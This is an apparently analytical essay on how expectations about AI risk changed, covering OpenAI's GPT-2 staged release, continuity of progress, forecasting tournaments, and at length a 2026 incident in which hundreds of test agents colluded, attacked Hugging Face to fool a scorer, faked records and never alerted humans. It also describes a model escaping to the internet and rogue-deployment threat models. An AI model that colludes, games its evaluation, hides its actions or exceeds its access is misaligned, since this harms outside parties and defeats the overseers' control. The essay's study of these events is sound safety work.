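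MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, objected that OpenAI had confused the pace of progress with its continuity. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend extrapolated from past data. OpenAI seemed to mean something closer to slow and manageable, yet it also expected AI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and an upheaval that large isn't safe just because it is predictable. The reply slightly overstates OpenAI's position when it describes centuries of change compressed into a few years, because the company said only that the transformation would start within a few years. Its main point still holds, since OpenAI never explained how much time it expected between one system and the next.

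### The GPT-2 release

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it released only a much smaller version, a decision it later called outsized caution. At the time, it called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months. OpenAI also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to allow time for a discussion.

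In May OpenAI adopted a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

| 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of the full model | What OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
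| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found, and several beneficial uses |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Little gain in credibility over the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

The outside researchers found some grounds for concern. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says that a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

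The delay may not have achieved much. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and by November others had released larger ones. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy, argues that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented replication. OpenAI still finished the staged release to give other developers a complete example to study.

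### Was OpenAI rewriting history?

Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to the new account within days. He said the release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also said that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless people who raised concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

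The records mostly support Brundage. The February announcement justified the decision by citing the misuse of existing text generators, such as for spam, rather than the prospect of a sudden AGI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the intervals between versions gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits, which is close to how it now describes iterative deployment. Brundage's account is a little simplified, though, because OpenAI hadn't promised in February to release the larger versions, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a change of position in May.

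One piece of evidence for OpenAI's account is a 2019 remark by Jack Clark, then its policy director, though it doesn't show that OpenAI expected a jump to AGI. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if anyone succeeded in building AGI, the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. This sounds like practising for AGI, but people would want such examples whether AGI arrived in one step or twenty.

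A year later, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive called the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment (Altman, 2026). The 2025 account had instead used GPT-2 to illustrate the approach that OpenAI abandoned. Altman thus conceded much of what Brundage had said.

Both versions treat the caution as a mistake because nothing terrible followed. But if OpenAI had seen a one-in-five chance of serious misuse in February 2019, it would still have thought a quiet outcome four times as likely as a bad one, so the quiet outcome hardly shows that the estimate was foolish. OpenAI could not take the weights back once it published them, whereas waiting only delayed their release by nine months. Mowshowitz defends the decision on these grounds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

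### Whether deployment aids safety

Even if progress is continuous, releasing models may not make AI safer. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from releases works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. But OpenAI's models sometimes differ greatly from earlier ones. Lessons about how people misuse a chatbot also might not apply much to an agent that can break into computers.

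Mowshowitz argues that safety methods can stop working at a particular level of ability even if ability rises smoothly, much as steadily heated water boils at a particular temperature. He supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He also says ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a rush of money and attention into AI. Whether that rush helped or hurt safety depends little on whether progress is gradual, but it matters when judging whether deployment aids safety.

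Some dangers also arise before a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. If a model can attack other computers during training, what the company learns from customers' use will come too late to prevent an attack.

OpenAI's inference is still right in many ordinary cases. Users do things with a model that testers didn't anticipate, and society can adapt to systems it has seen. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, unlike one whose weights are public. These are good reasons to release today's models step by step, even for a company that expects a jump in capabilities in 2030.

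### The record since 2019

The evidence mostly supports OpenAI on the narrower question of whether AI has progressed continuously. METR's time horizon grew from seconds to hours over a long series of models, many of which were commercially useful. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI would go straight from toy problems to changing the world. It also supports Christiano's prediction that valuable systems would come before overwhelming ones.

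The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in roughly a straight line. That month OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated the overall pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Reasoning training sped up progress without causing a large jump in scores. The index starts in December 2021, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's move from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and its data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

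In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. A line starting from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rising 14 points a year reaches 167 by then, and one starting from o3 in April 2025 reaches 169. The new score was about four to six months ahead of those trends. A jump of the kind Yudkowsky described would have been years ahead. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, which fits Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead of its rivals.

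An average over many tests can hide a sudden gain in a single, possibly dangerous ability, such as hacking. A straight line can also hide very fast change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* took the logarithm of METR's time horizon before looking for acceleration, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Growth is continuous whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every 3.6 months, but over two years the first rate multiplies it by about 11 and the second by about 100.

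The record is much weaker evidence against a future jump, because Bostrom expected the explosion only after AI took over most of the work of improving AI. The three columns in the table differ so little after six months that someone measuring with ordinary error might not know which column matched their situation. METR's finding that AI has begun to speed up AI research suggests that the most important part of Bostrom's prediction is only now becoming testable.

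OpenAI's chief scientist seems to agree. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development, and foresees "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years. This forecast restores the warning about the final stages that OpenAI gave in 2023 and left out in 2025. It isn't a return to the discontinuous view, though, because Pachocki attributes most progress to a steady increase in computing power.

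### Would OpenAI have accepted a costly conclusion?

A company that follows the evidence should be about as willing to delay as to launch a product when the evidence supports it. OpenAI did not do this very well in March 2025. Its staff knew as well as anyone that reasoning models had opened a new route to rapid improvement. Pachocki recalls that after seeing early results in 2023, he and a colleague spent a night at the office wondering how to alert people to what was coming. Yet in 2025 the company treated these models as something to release and learn from, and did not conclude that it needed more time between systems.

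OpenAI later accepted some conclusions that slowed its own research. By August 2026, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and tightened security at what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error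 to gain limited internet access in September, and that training had resumed by late October.

These pauses are fairly good evidence that OpenAI will act against its commercial interest. In Astra's case it didn't wait for proof. But according to Fortune, it had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to pause at that threshold. An embarrassing attack had also just made it harder to do nothing. The pauses were short, too. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he says OpenAI pursues self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Nobody has yet seen the company accept a conclusion that would make it lose its place among the leaders.

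### How a convenient belief can be right

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from released products fits OpenAI's commercial strategy, which is a reason to give the announcement itself little weight. If OpenAI had a 0.9 probability of adopting the view were it true and 0.75 were it false, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. But the company's motive has no effect on METR's measurements or Epoch's, and Hanson, who argued for gradual progress seven years before OpenAI existed, had no commercial interest in the view. That the continuous view makes OpenAI money is not a good reason to accept or reject it.

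The motive helps predict where errors will occur. OpenAI had good evidence that progress so far had been continuous, but much less support for the claim that deployment therefore aids safety. Its account of GPT-2 also conflicts with its own records. Both weaknesses favour releasing models, which is consistent with rationalization, but also with the way honest people simplify their past.

More specific commitments would have made it easier to tell which it was. OpenAI promised in 2023 to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms from deployment shifted, and in 2025 it acknowledged that a model's risks might become unacceptable, but it didn't say either time what observation would show that this had happened. For example, it could have stated how large a gain between two models would be too large for lessons from the first to apply to the second, and then delayed the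 second if the gain exceeded that limit.

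## How the 2026 Hugging Face attack changed expectations, and whose

Most of the changes of mind described so far took years. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and people across the field had to decide within days what the attack meant. A few wrote down which of their expectations had been wrong.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text using only that flaw. The benchmark's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs, which left many agents with tasks they could not complete honestly.

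In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI let them spend six days on its premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and had meant to keep each one isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software store. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

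Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had never included such a check. They started joint projects to fool the scorer, and some looked for information about it on Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, which began in earnest on July 11 and ended on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

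Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, investigators found that three to six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed with the investigators on seven questions, and ruled out all others. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators couldn't read about 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or what the agents did after July 13. By July 19, according to OpenAI,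 agents had gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters. In a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one commenter criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

### Cotra's five mistakes

Cotra had based her understanding of the attack on OpenAI's first statement and press coverage. She later published a list of five things she had been "very wrong about".

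| | What Cotra had thought | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents broke out separately, or one agent created several helpers | 1,200 separate agents formed large teams |
| Messaging | Reports of "notes" were garbled, or agents occasionally saw one another's files | Agents ran several active message boards |
| Goals | Agents wanted the answer key | Agents could already work out the answers and wanted to learn how to fool the scorer |
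| Cooperation | No earlier view stated | Agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group |
| Concealment | Agents hadn't yet made sophisticated attempts to hide misbehaviour | Agents studied how to falsify their records, and about 7% of transcripts contained faked commands |

The first three mistakes were about the facts of this attack, and anyone relying on the early reports could have made them. Platformer's columnist had also told readers that the agents wanted the answer key. The last two rows matter more for threat models because they concern what AI agents are inclined to do.

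Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. She thought another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company against the company's wishes. She expected agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. They might then bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring, and eventually control how it develops AI.

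Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months, so she added an explanation a few days later. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to take the first step, and it is specific enough to check. The "50%" is much harder to assess, because nobody has a scale for distance from takeover and she was extrapolating from two points. She also feared that the attack might be the last clear warning shot (a limited incident that shows a larger disaster is possible), because later agents could conceal their actions better.

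Cotra revised her timing more than her view of how AI could lead to harm. She had already warned publicly about rapid AI progress in 2023. She said that events had moved faster than she expected, as they had with her time-horizon forecast in January.

### An alignment failure or a security failure?

Many safety researchers saw the attack as evidence that companies can't give their models the right goals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it a wake-up call because the agents had cooperated so well, even sacrificing themselves for the group. Security specialists mostly saw it as a result of OpenAI skipping basic precautions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

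OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published about five weeks after it disclosed the attack, already had a section called "An ecosystem of misalignment", although threat rigidity would predict that a company under this much pressure would stick with the familiar explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) nonetheless complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI still treated the problem as mostly prosaic.

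The two explanations are compatible, because poor security explains why the attack succeeded but not why the agents attempted it. The attempt is therefore evidence about alignment methods regardless of the security. Better security is worth investing in because it would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed the agents' inclinations.

An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in AI makes a similar point in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. He grants that basic measures could have stopped the attacks, but argues that even someone who knew about every mistake wouldn't have predicted that agents would give up their own success for the group. He concludes that developers don't get the goals they train for, and that fixing the particular rewards behind this behaviour won't change that.

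He had expected language models to become ordinary, limited tools, as earlier AI methods did after seeming mysterious at first. The models still need far more data than people do, and they learn only superficially once training ends. But he no longer thinks such limitations "meaningfully limit the amount of risk" from further progress, because the models may keep getting better at steering the world anyway. His reasons include the attack, the models' breakthroughs in mathematics, and their help in building their successors.

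His other main claim is that tests are losing their value because models increasingly detect when people are watching. He expects a lot of future evidence that models are aligned, but thinks today's models may already be the most capable ones for which anyone can trust it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized its safety tests, which makes this plausible. But his view also means that good behaviour by future models would barely lower his estimate of the danger. Only evidence from inside the models could lower it much, and he doesn't say what that evidence would look like.

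### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

The attack clearly posed a problem for the views of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the best-known critics of the idea that AI will soon escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that people can and should stay in control of AI as they do of other tools, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

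In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) listed what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model before release. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could get better at hacking. OpenAI had made a mistake similar to the first, since its case for learning from deployment also assumed that the main dangers come after release.

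They now take a position between the security specialists and the safety researchers. They agree with the specialists that known methods would have prevented this attack, but say that controlling more capable agents is unsolved and needs new research. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They would rather spend additional money on control, which limits what agents can do regardless of the agents' aims, than on alignment. They deny that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves, and want defenses against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

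This is a real revision, though they kept the name and most of the framework. "No technical breakthroughs required" is hard to reconcile with "not a solved problem", unless the remaining research is routine. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest enough. In 2025 they took much of that effort for granted.

They also argue that the attack bore out one of their distinctive predictions, that AI would become dangerous gradually enough for people to notice, because the agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Cotra instead attributes this clumsiness to the agents trying to fool an automatic scorer, and thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning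 and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

If agents can't hide well yet, companies have time to prepare, but if the agents in this attack had no reason to hide from people, the next attack could be much harder to spot. The investigation couldn't settle which is true, because its agreed scope excluded what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Experiments that give agents a reason to deceive human investigators would be more informative than further argument about what happened in July.

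### Whether the camps came closer

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were describing advanced AI as transformative and taking seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expected the pace of change in society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's abilities. They wanted alignment to be one of a broad set of defenses and called society's resilience the most neglected of these. They also doubted that AI was close to doing open-ended research, since expert reviewers had rejected the papers that the best agents produced in their first test.

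This sounds closer to the safety researchers' view, but much of the agreement existed before the attack. In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI improving itself rapidly and possibly destroying humanity. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, so safety couldn't depend on training alone. They wanted to have AI companies independently audited and to prevent AI from running critical systems by itself or improving itself unmonitored.

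The attack made this shared list of measures more urgent and gave both sides a reason to add to it, but it did less to settle why the measures matter. Kapoor and Narayanan support stronger control because agents can carry out cyberattacks, while many safety researchers want it because they expect agents to seek power in general. Ngo made a similar point about monitoring, which people can build for different reasons.

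Other people refused to treat the attack as evidence of danger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes three common responses on social media that July: that OpenAI had staged or exaggerated the attack as marketing, that software has no intentions, and that the agents were copying hacker stories in their training data. The marketing theory fits the facts badly, because OpenAI had failed for days to notice that its agents were attacking a partner. The other two may be partly right, but they aren't reassuring. A company whose servers are under attack has the same problem whether or not the attacker has intentions, and models that imitate stories about rogue AI are not obviously safer than models that go rogue for some other reason.

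### What people had predicted before July

The attack bears on several older predictions, though few were precise enough to pass or fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares could claim the most support from the attack, and they did so in their one-year review with Sabien. The agents' search for access and resources fits their older argument. Its companion claim, that capable systems will try to stay in existence, fits less neatly, because several agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn something. An agent whose goal is to help the group could reasonably do this, so it doesn't refute the argument, but nobody in the field seems to have forecast agents with that goal. Mowshowitz remarked that people would have dismissed the investigators' findings as "too on the nose" if someone had posted them as fiction.

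The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick predicted in 2024 that a catastrophe from failed alignment was much more likely than one from a malevolent AI. In September 2026 he wrote in *Big AI to humanity* that this prediction was "ripening" in some sense. He still thought that stories of machines wiping out humanity distract people from realistic policies. The attack fits his prediction, since the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no malice toward Hugging Face. It also fits MIRI's argument, since MIRI has never expected malice either.

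OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Platformer thought the model behind the attack seemed to meet this definition, but OpenAI didn't answer when asked. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the company's coming Astra model as the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI had withdrawn the attacking model by then, so that model's classification no longer had much practical effect. The threshold was meant to give advance warning, but it had given none for the model that caused the harm.

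### How far one event should move anyone

As evidence, the 700 agents are close to a single observation, because about 95% of them were copies of one research model, and they were reading the same messages and persuading one another. Many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 1,200 on the main message board made up 6%. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Most of the other agents perhaps never found the board, so the 6% may understate how readily agents misbehave. The 90% may overstate it, because agents that had spent hours discussing how to cheat were already unusual.

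*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* records that in late July Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, warned worried people against overclaiming. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the attack couldn't show that such training fails. The August investigation only partly answered this. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and the public still doesn't know how it was trained. But about 5% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released and presumably trained to behave well. The Sol agents' behavior is therefore evidence against current training methods, but it is a small part of the evidence, and the rest may not count against them.

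The same post also criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the attack's limited damage as a reason to worry less. It points out that the first symptom of a cancer may be a mild cough, which tells the patient little about how the disease will develop. This seems right, because the earliest rogue agents are likely to be the least capable, so a mild first attack is about equally likely whether later ones will be manageable or disastrous. But then the attack's mildness can't support alarm either, and an estimate of how bad later attacks will be has to rest on other evidence.

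Tests of other companies' models gave better evidence than the attack did about whether the problem is unique to OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested in a study of hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time, though this was much less dramatic than the attack.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The *Highlights* post described this as baffling, because Altman knew the literature on AI risk, which had led people to expect such an attack. On that view, anyone who had understood the older arguments should barely have changed their mind in July. But Altman may have considered such an attack possible without expecting it that year.

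### What organizations did about it

OpenAI changed its policies the most. In August it required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. By November it was monitoring all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had also learned that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models.

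OpenAI's representatives said that the August measures came partly from Astra's hacking ability and were not a direct response to the attack, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Both problems arose within a few weeks, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the measures.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other outside groups would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. This goes well beyond six days of access after an emergency. Some of OpenAI's other changes are still proposals. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but the company was still working out the rules.

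METR changed its agenda and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, called for outside researchers to examine both what agents did in an incident and how their training led to it. Its own investigation covered only what the agents did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organization, STABL, which will measure AI's progress toward improving itself and study how institutions can adapt. They didn't say the attack prompted this, and the plan follows from views they already held.

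The most visible shift in tone came in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. None of them promised to slow down. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the attack as a reason for stricter standards across the industry, but left concrete proposals on pacing for later.

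Words like these can still change what other people expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points because of the letter. MIRI's Nate Soares called the letter too little, too late. Kokotajlo was judging whether governments were now more likely to act, and a public statement by so many insiders is relevant evidence for that.

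Anthropic's public response to the attack was also mostly a matter of tone. Ethan Perez, who leads its alignment team, said the company should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Adopting this as policy would be demanding for Anthropic, because OpenAI had to stop some of its training and use a lot of computing power for monitoring.

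## Forecasts and procedures meant to force revision

After the Hugging Face attack, Cotra could name five things she had got wrong, but hardly anyone had written down beforehand how such an attack should change their views. Researchers have devised several procedures to make people write this down in advance, or at least face opponents and evidence they might otherwise avoid.

### A tournament that paid people to persuade

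In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with very different views of humanity's future to forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting near-term events). They forecast for four months, first alone and then in teams, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

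Questions about distant dates such as 2100 could not be resolved in time to award prizes, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. This gave participants a reason to learn what their opponents thought, but not to agree with them, and few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

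Three years later the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to what AI then achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
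| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models. Treating them as independent would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view, but the true ratio is probably closer to the 3.7 from the Olympiad result alone.

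Across all the scored questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected far too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, for example. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so a formula that always predicts no change scores well. It would keep scoring well every year until a catastrophe happened, which is a serious drawback when using these scores to judge people who warn of catastrophe.

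The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risks to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and beliefs about any of those risks. This is not very surprising, because someone can predict a mathematics score correctly and still be wrong about whether a much more capable AI would turn against people. More questions can be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

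Scores can still help a forecaster find a particular mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own for a newer panel that the institute runs. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

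Todd traced his errors to two habits. He had set his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, in case the fast one didn't last. He had also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise, since a move from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and made better forecasts afterwards. Those corrections concern the speed of AI progress, and the scores did not test his reasons for thinking AI dangerous.

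### Worried and unworried people in one project

The institute next tried adversarial collaboration, a smaller and more intensive method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 22 people. The concerned group was all experts, and the skeptical group was mostly superforecasters. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk the most.

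Over the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%, and no crux came close. One of the best cruxes was whether outside evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The events of July 2026 are relevant to that question but don't settle it, so it may soon be possible to check whether the participants change their minds as much as they said they would.

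The project was more successful at finding where the two groups disagreed. They had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030 and mostly disagreed about what would follow. When the institute asked about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, counting extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being, the skeptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many skeptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong but expected it to take much longer. If so, arguing about current models was unlikely to bring the groups together, however well each side understood the other.

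The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how persuadable most people are. But these participants had time, pay and informed opponents, and people in most disputes about threat models have none of those.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have revised their estimates the most openly. They published that scenario in April 2025 with many numerical predictions so that they could later compare its pace with that of real events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and his colleague Eli Lifland have also published their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's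 median was roughly 2070. By November 2020 it was 2030.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Arguments and models based on benchmark trends |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Slower progress than feared; corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events lagging behind the scenario; a new model's early results |
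| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon; Claude Opus 4.6 |

The change in August 2025 shows how much an update depends on what the forecaster had expected. Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with a historical average of about 210. But he had thought a much bigger jump was possible, so even unusually fast progress led him to expect AGI later. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and moved his own date later too.

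Publishing the model also let other people find its faults. Some of the corrections that moved Lifland's date in July 2025 followed an outside critic's detailed review. Lifland had also considered a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

The group's openness led to some misleading press coverage. When it published its new model, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. They had mostly compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median or a typical model result in the new one. The most likely year can be 2027 even if the chance that AGI arrives after 2027 is well above half. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. A more cautious group might have decided that it was safer to publish nothing.

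Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%. The figure depends on what they counted. One critic pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the extra speed AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centers came much closer to its predictions. Since the scenario's danger comes from AI speeding up AI research, the 17% figure probably deserved more weight than the others.

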